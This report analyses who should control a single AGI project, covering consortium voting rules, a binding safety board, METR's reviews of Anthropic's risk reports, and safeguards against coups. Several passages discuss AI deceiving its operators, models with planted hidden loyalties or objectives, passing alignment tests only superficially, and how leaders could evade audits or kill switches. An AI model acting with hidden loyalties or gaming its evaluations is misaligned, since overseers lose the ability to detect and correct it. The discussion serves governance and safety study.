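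Outsiders could have more security without full votes. Fung and Gray note that people can influence a decision by speaking in a council, or through a law that obliges the people in charge to examine how the decision affects them. A consortium could let non-members speak before it raised or lowered the training limit. It could also publish its reasons and let an independent panel decide whether a country had broken the terms. The United States would keep its full 52 per cent under these measures. Some of the benefits would become less like favours and more like rights, though the people who received them would still not be governing themselves.

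### The case against global democracy

In their Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if the first AGI project might become a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it rather than the whole world. They give three arguments, starting with the one they think is least controversial.

The first is that the United States would never agree to a global democracy, because it would have to give up too much power. Pushing hard for one might prevent any international project and leave the US government to build AGI alone. This could well be true, and it gives Kenyans and Brazilians a good reason to prefer Intelsat for AGI to the likely alternative. But it doesn't show that the founders have a right to rule them, since people can sensibly prefer one illegitimate authority to a worse one.

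Pressure from other countries could also change an American refusal. MacAskill lists threats they could make, such as withholding chip-making machines, supplying China instead or closing their markets to American AI. He thinks the threats needn't be very credible, since his plan asks so little of the United States. If the chip-making countries can carry out these threats, they might be able to demand that the United States accept less than half the votes, or that other democracies become founders.

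The second argument is that global democracy would add little. MacAskill and Hadshar want people with a variety of moral views in charge, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and have to compromise with the others. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Besides, most beings who matter morally, including future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, would have no vote in either system.

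Counting in orders of magnitude makes excluding most of humanity look like a small loss. By the same reasoning, the United States could take the vote away from nine-tenths of its citizens and lose only one order of magnitude. Nobody would accept this, because each citizen has a claim to a vote whether or not it adds to the variety of opinions. The count is also a doubtful measure of variety, since the nine founders are rich allies and most of the world's Muslims, Hindus and Africans live elsewhere. The fact that future people and animals can't vote is hardly a reason to exclude adults who can.

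MacAskill and Hadshar's third argument, which they expect to be the most controversial, is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of military government or a strong leader for their own country. In the countries most likely to join a multinational project, the figure was 31 per cent. They name eight of these countries in a footnote, and the eight are the founders of Intelsat for AGI except New Zealand.

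The figures seem to come from a 2023 survey of the same 24 countries, reported in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew's headline figure is a median of 31 per cent across all 24, ranging from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. MacAskill and Hadshar probably got 64 per cent by weighting each country by its population. If so, leaving out India, which has about two-fifths of the people in these countries, would lower the figure to roughly 49 per cent. The Independent reported that majorities in the same survey rejected autocracy in all but five countries.

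Weighting by population is a fair way to estimate what a worldwide electorate would be like, and the concern behind the number has some basis. Pew found more support for authoritarian rule in countries where fewer people think it is important for opposition parties to operate freely. In Indonesia, 77 per cent supported at least one authoritarian system and only 47 per cent considered free opposition parties important. Voters like these might elect representatives who cared little about checks on a superintelligence project.

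But the survey is weak evidence about how people would want such a project run. Pew asked people about governing their own country, and someone who would like a strong leader at home may strongly object to a foreign one commanding superintelligence. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone proposed abolishing it, and the share who did reached one per cent only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

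In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. They found that international majorities rejected a world government only when the proposal didn't specify its form and the analysis gave every country equal weight. This suggests that world government is less unpopular than experts tend to assume, though it doesn't show that people want a global AI parliament.

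The survey argument would also exclude people whom nobody wants to exclude. Pew Research Center found that 47 per cent of Britons with below-median incomes supported an authoritarian system, compared with 27 per cent of those with higher incomes. If support for strong leaders justified denying people a vote, poorer Britons would have to lose theirs before many foreigners did. Democracies normally guard against such leaders with constitutions and courts that limit whoever wins, and a global project could have such limits too.

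MacAskill and Hadshar have better arguments against two simple voting rules. If each country had one vote, around a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. One vote per person would let a country gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They therefore prefer fixed, weighted votes. They admit that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed. Fixing the weights also doesn't require giving the United States 52 per cent at the start.

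These arguments also don't limit the founders to nine countries. Many democracies are missing from the list, including France, Italy, Spain, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. Adding those six would bring in about 500 million people and raise the founders' share of the world's population from 9 per cent to about 15 per cent. The United States could keep all its equity, because the founders' test counts countries, not shares, but it would need the support of nine of the 14 other governments for a major decision instead of five of eight. Decisions would probably take longer, and the founders might find it harder to agree to change course if the project were unsafe. It would also be harder for one government to run the project through a few close allies.

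## How the principal could be held to account

Voting rules determine whose agreement a project needs before it acts. They help less once a president, director or council has begun to misuse the project, because someone else then has to find out, object and respond.

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a now-standard definition of accountability. It is a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. A court, a parliament, an auditor or a newspaper can be a forum. For a single AI project the actor is the principal, and a proposed forum must be able to get the information it needs, judge what it learns, and impose consequences that the principal would mind.

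Passing two of the tests may not be enough. Members of the Senate intelligence committee knew for years that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. One of them, Ron Wyden, warned that the public would be angry if it knew what the government was doing, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. Little changed until Edward Snowden leaked documents about the program in 2013.

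### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a set of forums for a project run by the US government, centred on a board of civilian experts whose decisions would be binding. The committee that advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 is the example to avoid. The four physicists on its panel weren't full members, and officials were free to ignore them.

The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board at set checkpoints. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The checkpoints would come before and after pre-training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anybody can yet write a full safety case for models much more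 advanced than those of 2025, and so expects the project to need pauses.

Between checkpoints, the teams would report to the board at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor or a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a message system for urgent threats that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

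Any technical employee who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run immediately, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The employee would go to a single duty officer, whom the project would keep away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour the employee would have to justify the halt in writing. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. A saboteur could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse also offers a weaker version in which employees can only request a pause. The president could also order a halt, but could not start a run that the board had refused.

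Less urgent disagreements would go through a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the complaint. The employee can stay anonymous by sending a representative, and can appeal. An inspector general with technical staff would also investigate the project, with legal power to demand records and issue subpoenas. As of 2025, the law protected contractors who reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

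In theory, this design would keep the board well informed, because its members would have the same access to data centres and staff as contractors working on site, but they might not have time to use that access. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. At that speed, a quarterly report would cover seven and a half years of progress at the old rate. The project would therefore need a hard limit on how much AI could speed up its research, and a principal who feared a rival would want to raise that limit.

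People able to judge the safety cases would also be hard to find. Reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but there is no accepted way to calculate a similar figure for AI. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Many of those who know the subject work for companies that the project would absorb.

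### The nuclear precedents

Two American nuclear bodies are the closest models for the board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the government's own weapons plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors.

| | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Hastings-Woodhouse's AI board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to five nuclear safety experts | Five commissioners, with no expertise required by statute | Civilian experts in AI risk |
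| Information | The Energy Department must let it into nuclear facilities | Licence applications and inspections | Full access to sites and staff, plus compulsory reports |
| Judgement | Safety of weapons plants | Safety of reactors and nuclear materials | Technical safety of training and internal use |
| Consequences | The department must answer its recommendations but may reject them | It can make binding rules and refuse a licence | It can stop the project at a checkpoint |

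Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding powers over a government programme that resembles a weapons programme. Neither precedent provides this, because the commission that has binding powers mostly regulates companies, and the body that monitors the government can only give advice. The commission has nearly 3,000 employees for 54 nuclear power plants, so an AI board would need far more than a few distinguished members.

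The president nominates the members of both bodies and the Senate confirms them. No more than three of the five members of the weapons-plant board may belong to one party. If the AI board had the same rule and needed four votes out of five to pass a checkpoint, the president's party could not pass one by itself, and any two members could prevent it from passing. But over time a president could nominate all five members and look for people outside the party who were unlikely to say no.

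A president can also try to dismiss members who have said no. In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson said that Trump had given no cause, although the statute requires one. That January, Trump had dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later ruled those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. If an AI board's members could be removed as easily, the board might delay the principal by a few months, which would be useful but much weaker than a veto.

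### What the board may not judge

Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board decide whether a model was technically safe to train or use. As far as possible, the board would leave decisions about strategic uses to the wider policy establishment and a new division for intelligence and crisis planning, which might be an office in the Defense Department. This limit is sensible because a few unelected experts deciding how the country used superintelligence would themselves be a dangerous concentration of power.

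But the officials who would then decide include the president, whom a forum most needs to check. Suppose the president wants a model that writes extremely persuasive political messages. The board can ask whether the model might escape, deceive its operators or help a terrorist build a weapon. If the model passes, the board has no clear ground for refusing it. Yet a would-be autocrat needs a model that reliably does as it is told, so better technical safety could increase the danger of this kind of abuse.

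Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the line between safety and strategy is blurred. If officials wanted AI to make intelligence forecasts, the board could check how often the model made things up, but would find it harder to judge whether anyone should act on the forecasts. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the general danger of concentrated power as beyond the paper's scope, but says the project should prepare for insiders who try to seize power, and mentions emergency shutdowns and military intervention as possible responses. These could work against a rogue director, but stopping a president would depend on soldiers acting against their own commander-in-chief.

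### What outside reviewers can establish

Congress might also ask independent reviewers to watch the project. Anthropic's dealings with METR are the best evidence of how much such reviewers can find out. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and METR read a fuller private version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part METR chose, which covers whether the models might act dangerously against their developers' wishes.

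Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

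The reviewers could find flaws in Anthropic's argument and warn the public that the full evidence looked worse. They could not show that the models were safe, and readers can't check the warning because they can't see the examples. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from the company's report, so they would probably have missed anything it omitted. Reviewers are not in a strong position when they need the actor's permission to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, though it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

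Withholding evidence can mislead people even when every public sentence is true. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A principal could mislead a legislature in the same way.

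Anthropic has since given METR better terms. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced them on 15 October. Six METR staff now have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic can redact confidential information, and did so heavily in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed. But METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, though it doesn't let them check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,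 according to METR, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR's judgements also have no automatic consequences. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. METR could not make the company withdraw a model or stop training the next one.

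Better access may not make the judgements reliable either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. Financial auditors can apply accounting standards, but AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to pass such tests. If reviewers have to rely on their own judgement, it matters a lot that other people can see the evidence and dispute their conclusions.

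A state project would probably be harder to review than Anthropic. Anthropic has some reason to let METR review it because it has customers, investors and regulators to reassure. A monopoly has less need to reassure anyone, and a government can classify the evidence, making it a crime for a reviewer to describe it. Congress could reduce this problem by giving reviewers a legal right to say when officials had removed material from a review and whether the removal changed the conclusion.

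### Rules for the AI and for the people using it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar address political abuse much more directly. The remedies in their Forethought report on coups are meant to prevent AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and a leader's exclusive access to the best AI.

The first proposal is a set of rules for legitimate use, to be written into the model specification and the contracts under which governments buy AI. The AI should obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Government AI should not serve a party or a politician's campaign. AI that does research should refuse to help anyone get around the project's security or plant a secret loyalty. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Military AI should also come from several independent projects, which is impossible if there is only one project.

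The rule about obeying the law would make the AI refuse unlawful orders and would also give legislators some control over it. They could change what the AI would refuse to do by changing the law, without needing the project's permission.

The law is often unclear, and somebody has to decide what it requires. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its specification, those people could have intended something that nobody else would find in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee could take power by ruling that it was entitled to it. Today, if a supreme court announced that it was also the legislature and the executive, the army would be unlikely to support it, but an AI trained to defer completely to a committee might obey a similar ruling. If the AI relies on its own reading of the law, it may act on a loophole that everyone else had missed.

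Davidson and colleagues think it would be more promising for the AI to predict what a committee would say if its members were sane and acting in good faith, though they admit this is less well defined. Their firmest recommendation is to test the AI on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on it.

A law-following AI would also fail to prevent abuses that the law allows. A principal with a loyal majority in the legislature could make an abusive order legal. Many abuses are already legal, because governments have powers they rarely use for lack of staff. With millions of AI workers, a leader could enforce every minor regulation against opponents and leave supporters alone.

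### Audits and shared access

A rule in the model specification has no effect if someone has trained the AI to ignore it, so auditors check models for hidden goals. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective. Auditors with access to the model's training data discovered it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and colleagues conclude that auditors need the training data, and ideally also the code that produced it and the record of who changed that code.

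The project could also make a secret loyalty harder to plant. One team would write the model specification, another would turn it into training data, and a third would train the model, so a plotter would need helpers on several teams. The project would keep a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several secure places so it could detect any later changes. All of these measures have to work against the project's most senior people, since they are the most able to demand special access.

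A monopoly makes the audits less convincing, because auditors could not use a rival's AI to check the project's models. If the project had planted a secret loyalty in all its models, the ones the auditors used might help hide it.

Sharing access to the AI gives other people some ability to check the principal. Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all parties, auditors, many of the project's employees and ideally friendly foreign governments to have the same AI for political strategy as the head of state. An opposition party could use it to search government contracts for signs of corruption, or to work out what the head of state was planning. Some abilities are too dangerous to share this widely. The people securing important computer systems should get hacking tools first, and several government bodies should oversee weapons research.

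Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralising AI development unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If a government did create a single project, they would prefer a partnership to nationalisation, let several organisations sell access to the models, and have legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project. They also suggest requiring the legislature's approval to appoint or remove the project's top officials. In the United States, requiring approval for removal might well be unconstitutional for executive branch officials, because in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster.

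### Whether the safeguards would survive

Each of these safeguards can be changed. The table shows who could change each one in a state-run project, and how a principal might try to get around it without winning a vote to abolish it.

| Safeguard | Who could change it | How a determined principal might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on partisan use in the model specification | Whoever approves the specification | Use a copy of the model without the ban |
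| Ban on partisan use in a government contract | The government and its supplier together | Take control of the supplier |
| Loyalty audits | The project's leaders, unless a statute requires audits | Choose friendly auditors or withhold the training data |
| Equal access for legislators | The project's leaders, unless a statute guarantees it | Suspend access after an alleged leak |
| Separate teams for each stage of training | The project's leaders | Replace the teams with obedient AI |

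Davidson and colleagues recognise that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because a leader would find some of them hard to remove alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. This argument is good when several companies supply the government, but it mostly fails if the government owns the only supplier, because the leader then controls both sides of the contract.

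The argument about opportunity is better. Few leaders take office with a plan to become dictators, and some may consider it only when it looks easy. A president might ask an unrestricted AI how to get a programme through a hostile legislature, and the AI might suggest a deniable way to bypass it. If no unrestricted AI exists, that conversation never takes place, so a safeguard can prevent some coups even if a determined person could remove it.

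A safeguard can also work as an alarm, because a president who has to dismiss auditors, cut off the opposition's access or rewrite a published specification shows everyone that something is wrong. The alarm is useful only while people outside the project can still act on it, so these safeguards need to be in place before AI has replaced most soldiers and officials. A leader will also find it easier to justify removing a safeguard that slows everyone's work, which is a practical reason to make safeguards quick and convenient.

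### Weights and switches in several countries

A single country's government could remove every safeguard in the table. Intelsat for AGI, MacAskill's Forethought plan for a consortium, would put some safeguards outside any one government's control. It would require a special majority to change the limits on the model specification, such as the ban on loyalty to one country or person.

MacAskill would back this up with physical controls. If it is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founding countries a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless six of them agreed. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project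 once it has built AGI.

Requiring other countries' help to decrypt the model's weights could give them much stronger control than a right to vote, because a government can ignore a vote but can't run a model it can't decrypt. A principal who wanted to train a disloyal successor would also need their help to unlock the existing weights, so at least some of those countries would have a chance to ask what the work was for.

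The protection is strongest when the model isn't running, but the model has to run to be useful, and the chips running it normally need decrypted weights. The United States would have physical control of half those chips. Its officials could send soldiers into a data centre and try to copy the weights and disable the kill switch before another government noticed. Engineers might be able to make this very difficult, but the host country would control the building and have plenty of time to practise.

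A kill switch is also a clumsy punishment, because by the time a government had a reason to use it, its own hospitals, banks and army might depend on the same data centres. The principal would know this, and might expect governments to tolerate anything short of an obvious coup. A switch that could shut down one use of the AI without stopping the rest would be a more believable threat, though harder to build.

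The United States might also object that the two-thirds rule, read literally, would let six of its allies decrypt the weights without American consent. Even a president willing to accept limits on American power might refuse to sign that. Adding a requirement for American consent would solve the problem without letting the United States act alone.

### An order against domestic opponents

In September 1972, White House counsel John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of hundreds of people connected with President Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe.

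Suppose a later president gives a similar list to the director of a single AI project four months before an election. The list has 500 candidates, donors and journalists on it. The president wants the AI to search government records for anything a prosecutor could charge them with, and to write messages to discourage their supporters from voting. Congress has adopted all of Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features, and the board approved the model for government work a year ago.

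Very few people would learn of the order at first. Investigating 500 people used to take hundreds of investigators, some of whom would probably have talked. Now the president needs only the director and perhaps three or four operators. The board would not hear about the order through its checkpoints, because nobody is training a new model. The board would hear if the model needed access to new data, such as tax returns, but officials might already have granted that access to catch tax evaders.

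The operators could refuse, as Walters did. But the president would need to replace only a few people, and could choose loyal replacements. The employees' power to halt the project would not help, because in Hastings-Woodhouse's design it applies to training runs and this model is already in use. An operator could use the dissent channel, but its panel would consist of technical experts who expected complaints about unsafe models.

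Whether the AI refused would depend on its specification and on how the director phrased the request. An AI trained to follow the law and avoid partisan work should refuse if the director mentions the election. But the director could instead ask for a routine check of unpaid taxes, with the 500 names mixed in among 50,000 others, and make the remaining requests on different days. Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse is visible only across many sessions. People who know each operator's job would therefore need to review the logs as well.

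The inspector general could demand those logs and would probably understand them, but has no power to stop the work. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, and the public version can follow up to 60 days later, so the public might wait eight months for a report on something that mattered within four months. Reports of flagrant abuses must reach Congress within seven days of the inspector general reporting them to the head of the agency. But if the Pentagon ran the project, the defence secretary could block the investigation on national security grounds, though Congress would have to be told. The president might also dismiss the inspector general.

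The board could order a halt, but its authority covers only technical safety, and the AI would be working perfectly. Courts could protect some of the 500 if prosecutors charged them. But under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who claim the government singled them out must first produce some evidence that it left similar people alone, and that evidence would be in the project's logs. Voters who received discouraging messages would probably never know where the messages came from.

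Telling a newspaper might be the fastest way for an employee to stop the scheme, because a president would want to avoid bad publicity before an election. But whistleblower law generally protects people who use official channels, not those who give classified documents to journalists. Hastings-Woodhouse's wider protection covers people trying to prevent a catastrophic incident, and it isn't clear that harassing 500 people would count as one. The employee would have to either report to officials whom the president could dismiss or go to a newspaper and risk prison.

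The president's opponents would have a much better chance if Congress had also adopted Davidson and colleagues' remedies. Legislators from both parties would receive records of how the government used the AI, and would have AI as capable as the government's to search them. They might notice within days that the government had given the 500 names unusual attention. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, and the project could extend this to requests for help persecuting opponents.

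Legislators could then make the order public even if it was secret. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Congress could also hold hearings, cut off the project's money or impeach the president. Impeachment would be slow, and removing the president would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so members of the president's own party would have to agree.

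The president could respond by cutting off the legislators' access and blaming a security breach. That would not hide the order if they had already seen the logs, and it would give judges, officials and voters a reason to believe the accusation. But if AI loyal to the president had already replaced most of the officials and soldiers, being found out might have no consequences.

In MacAskill's consortium, foreign governments might learn of the order too. His draft treaty contains a commitment not to use AI to persecute people on a country's own soil, although it lists this among the benefits for non-members. Enforcing the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, and the other members together could have at most 48 per cent, so they could not enforce that commitment against the United States by a vote. They could still refuse to decrypt the weights the next time the project needed them, or use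 the kill switches. Canada's prime minister would then have to decide whether to shut down, for the sake of 500 Americans, AI that Canadian hospitals relied on, and might well send a diplomatic protest instead.

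## Why proposals leave legitimacy for later

Checks on a single AI project would be easiest to set up before it succeeds, while outsiders can still insist on them. But most proposals and plans for such a project leave open who should control it and by what right. Some omit the question, while William MacAskill deliberately postpones it and sets a deadline for answering it. Postponing the question needs more defence than omitting it, because postponement puts someone in charge in the meantime. An omission may only reflect the limits of one paper, and someone else can fill the gap.

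### What the authors wrote

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge into a government project, with Congress involved partly to provide checks and balances. He leaves the details as "a story for another day", though near the end of the essay he asks how the checks and balances would work, observes that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out", and calls most other disputes about AI governance a sideshow. In a footnote he passes the problem to researchers who study how government science succeeds or fails, but he asks them how to make the project effective, not what would entitle anyone to run it.

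In their paper on MAGIC, the treaty-based monopoly, Hausenloy and colleagues write that they "do not address the political feasibility" of banning everyone else's advanced AI, or the laws that would enforce the ban. They describe the facility in some detail, including its biometric locks and security patrols, and suggest that Singapore might be a good place for it. But they give no voting rule, and they don't say who would decide when the project's existing systems were "sufficiently safe" for research to move on to general-purpose AI.

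Hastings-Woodhouse, who designed safety features for a US government project, puts the danger of concentrated power "beyond the scope" of the report, while asking others to take it seriously. In discussing how much risk to accept, Hastings-Woodhouse still suggests that the project might tolerate less risk of losing control of its AI than of concentrating power. These priorities may be right, but somebody would have to decide how much concentrated power was acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants planning for the period after AGI to start when the project does, "if not long before". The plans mostly concern hostile states and barely cover what the project would owe citizens at home.

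MacAskill's Forethought plan for a consortium is the clearest case of deliberate postponement. His draft treaty is "an interim arrangement", and permanent terms would replace it by 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever came sooner.

Setting a deadline is much better than saying nothing about the permanent terms, but MacAskill doesn't specify who would write them, how they would vote on them or what would happen if they missed the date. The five years would start when the project reached AGI, which an expert committee would determine if necessary. He doesn't say who would appoint the committee, and the appointment isn't on his list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably make it alone with 52 per cent of the votes. A committee friendly to the United States could then delay the start of the five years, though the 2045 deadline would still apply.

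Harris and Harris, in the Gladstone AI study of a national project, are a partial exception. They list oversight among such a project's main problems and want to ensure that "no single person or group" can use superintelligence unchecked. They would probably ask for approval from several leaders before a dangerous training run. These leaders would represent strategy, security and control of the AI, but none would represent the public. The chapter on the chain of command consists largely of questions and takes up about five of the study's 62 pages, compared with about 26 on security.

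They also argue that security can't be "bolted on later", because secure buildings and chips take years to produce. Oversight is much the same, because Congress would need time to pass a law and inspectors would need time to learn what they were inspecting.

### Reasons for waiting

The authors state some of their reasons openly. Others are inferences from what they wrote.

| Reason | What authors state | What is only an inference |
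|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris say that time is short | That this is why they leave questions about control open |
| Feasibility | MacAskill says the United States would not accept a much smaller share of power | Nothing |
| Limited scope | Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentrated power; Hausenloy and colleagues exclude feasibility and legislation | That MAGIC has no voting rule for the same reason |
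| A descriptive aim | Aschenbrenner says he is mainly making a prediction | That this is why he says so little about what would justify the project |
| States bring legitimacy with them | MacAskill and Hadshar say that governments have more of it than companies | That the other authors assume this too |
| People will decide better later, with AI's help | MacAskill and Hadshar | Nothing |

Urgency is a poor reason for putting off questions of legitimacy. Harris and Harris expect the government to recognise the need for a project "abruptly", and think everyone will then wish they had had more time to plan. If so, people should work out the chain of command now, because they won't have time to do it carefully later.

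People also make decisions about control whether or not anyone debates them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) accepts that developers can't help unverified strangers make a pathogen, but objects that someone is making such trade-offs for the public "in the dark". It also disputes the usual excuse that the United States must centralise to beat China, arguing that an authoritarian state will always be better at centralising because it faces no political consequences at home.

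Feasibility is a more serious reason. Forethought's plan lists its aims in roughly descending order of importance and puts feasibility first. MacAskill says his consortium would be less legitimate than a project led by the United Nations but more feasible. Even a perfectly fair treaty would protect nobody if the United States refused to sign it. But feasibility can't explain why MAGIC proposes no voting rule, because Hausenloy and colleagues had set aside the question of what governments would accept and so could have proposed any rule.

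A crisis also changes what is feasible. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered ideas for international control of atomic energy that would normally have seemed naive. MacAskill expects something similar with AI, and wants detailed plans ready in case political opinion shifts suddenly. That is a good argument for also preparing a plan that would require more of the United States than it would accept today, since leaders in a hurry will probably use whatever somebody has already drafted.

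A single paper can reasonably leave aside the question of who should control the project, but it becomes a problem when nearly every paper does so. A government that suddenly wanted a project could find detailed advice on data centres, safety cases and export controls, but very little on who should give the project its orders.

Aschenbrenner's descriptive aim only partly excuses him for leaving legitimacy for later, because he also gives advice. He thinks the government should start earlier if it is going to take charge anyway. His list of what it could do with the extra couple of years includes improving security, briefing officials and building "a functioning merged lab", but not deciding who would oversee the lab.

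Proposals probably leave legitimacy for later in large part because of an assumption that state control would make a project legitimate. In their note on world government for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar write that governments have "far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power". That is true, but it doesn't show that governments have enough legitimacy for a monopoly on superintelligence, which no electorate or treaty has ever authorised. Someone who overlooks this may think that a project needs no further justification once a president or a treaty is in charge.

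The best reason for waiting is that people might decide better later. MacAskill and Hadshar think that designing a good world government for after AGI is very hard, and that people will do "a much better job of it" after more thought and with AI to help. This is surely right for some questions. Nobody today knows whether digital minds will exist in large numbers or what rights they should have, and a rule written now could be badly wrong for a very long time.

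The AI giving the advice would belong to the project, whose principal would have approved the model specification. A slight bias towards the existing arrangement would be hard to detect. Like auditors, negotiators under a monopoly would have no up-to-date rival model to check the advice against.

### Why a promise to renegotiate may not bind

Waiting changes who has power as well as what people know. Suppose the leading country in a consortium promises to renegotiate the terms after the project succeeds. Breaking the promise would gain it 20 units of whatever it values. Before success, its partners can make it lose 30 units, for instance by withholding chip-making machines. After success, the project has all the chips it needs and its AI does the research, so the partners can't make it lose anything.

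| | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain from breaking the promise | 20 | 20 |
| Cost its partners can impose | 30 | 0 |
| Net result for the leader | −10 | +20 |

The leader would lose 10 by breaking the promise before success and gain 20 by breaking it afterwards. So the leader has a reason to keep the promise only before success, when it requires nothing because the talks aren't due yet. Partners who understood this would consider the promise nearly worthless when they signed, and would ask for something they could hold on to.

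A safeguard that still worked after success would change the result, but it would have to be reliable. If the leader gained 20 by breaking the promise, and the partners had a kill switch that reduced the leader's payoff by 30 when it worked, the switch would have to work more than two times in three to outweigh the gain. Success could easily make the gain larger, and if it reached 200, even a certain penalty of 30 would not prevent the leader from breaking the promise.

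Countries don't act only on calculations like these. A president might keep the promise out of principle, or because voters at home would be ashamed to break it. But then the partners would depend on the leader's good character, which the treaty was supposed to avoid. Reputation is also a weaker restraint on a country that no longer needs anyone's trust.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a related argument for making some agreements early. Suppose the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, it should value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would be far better for both.

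Now suppose everyone learns that the United States has a 95 per cent chance of winning. By the same method, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units to the United States and fewer than 2 to China. The United States would refuse an even split, while China would accept almost anything. In this example, an even split is possible only while neither side's chance of winning is above about 92 per cent.

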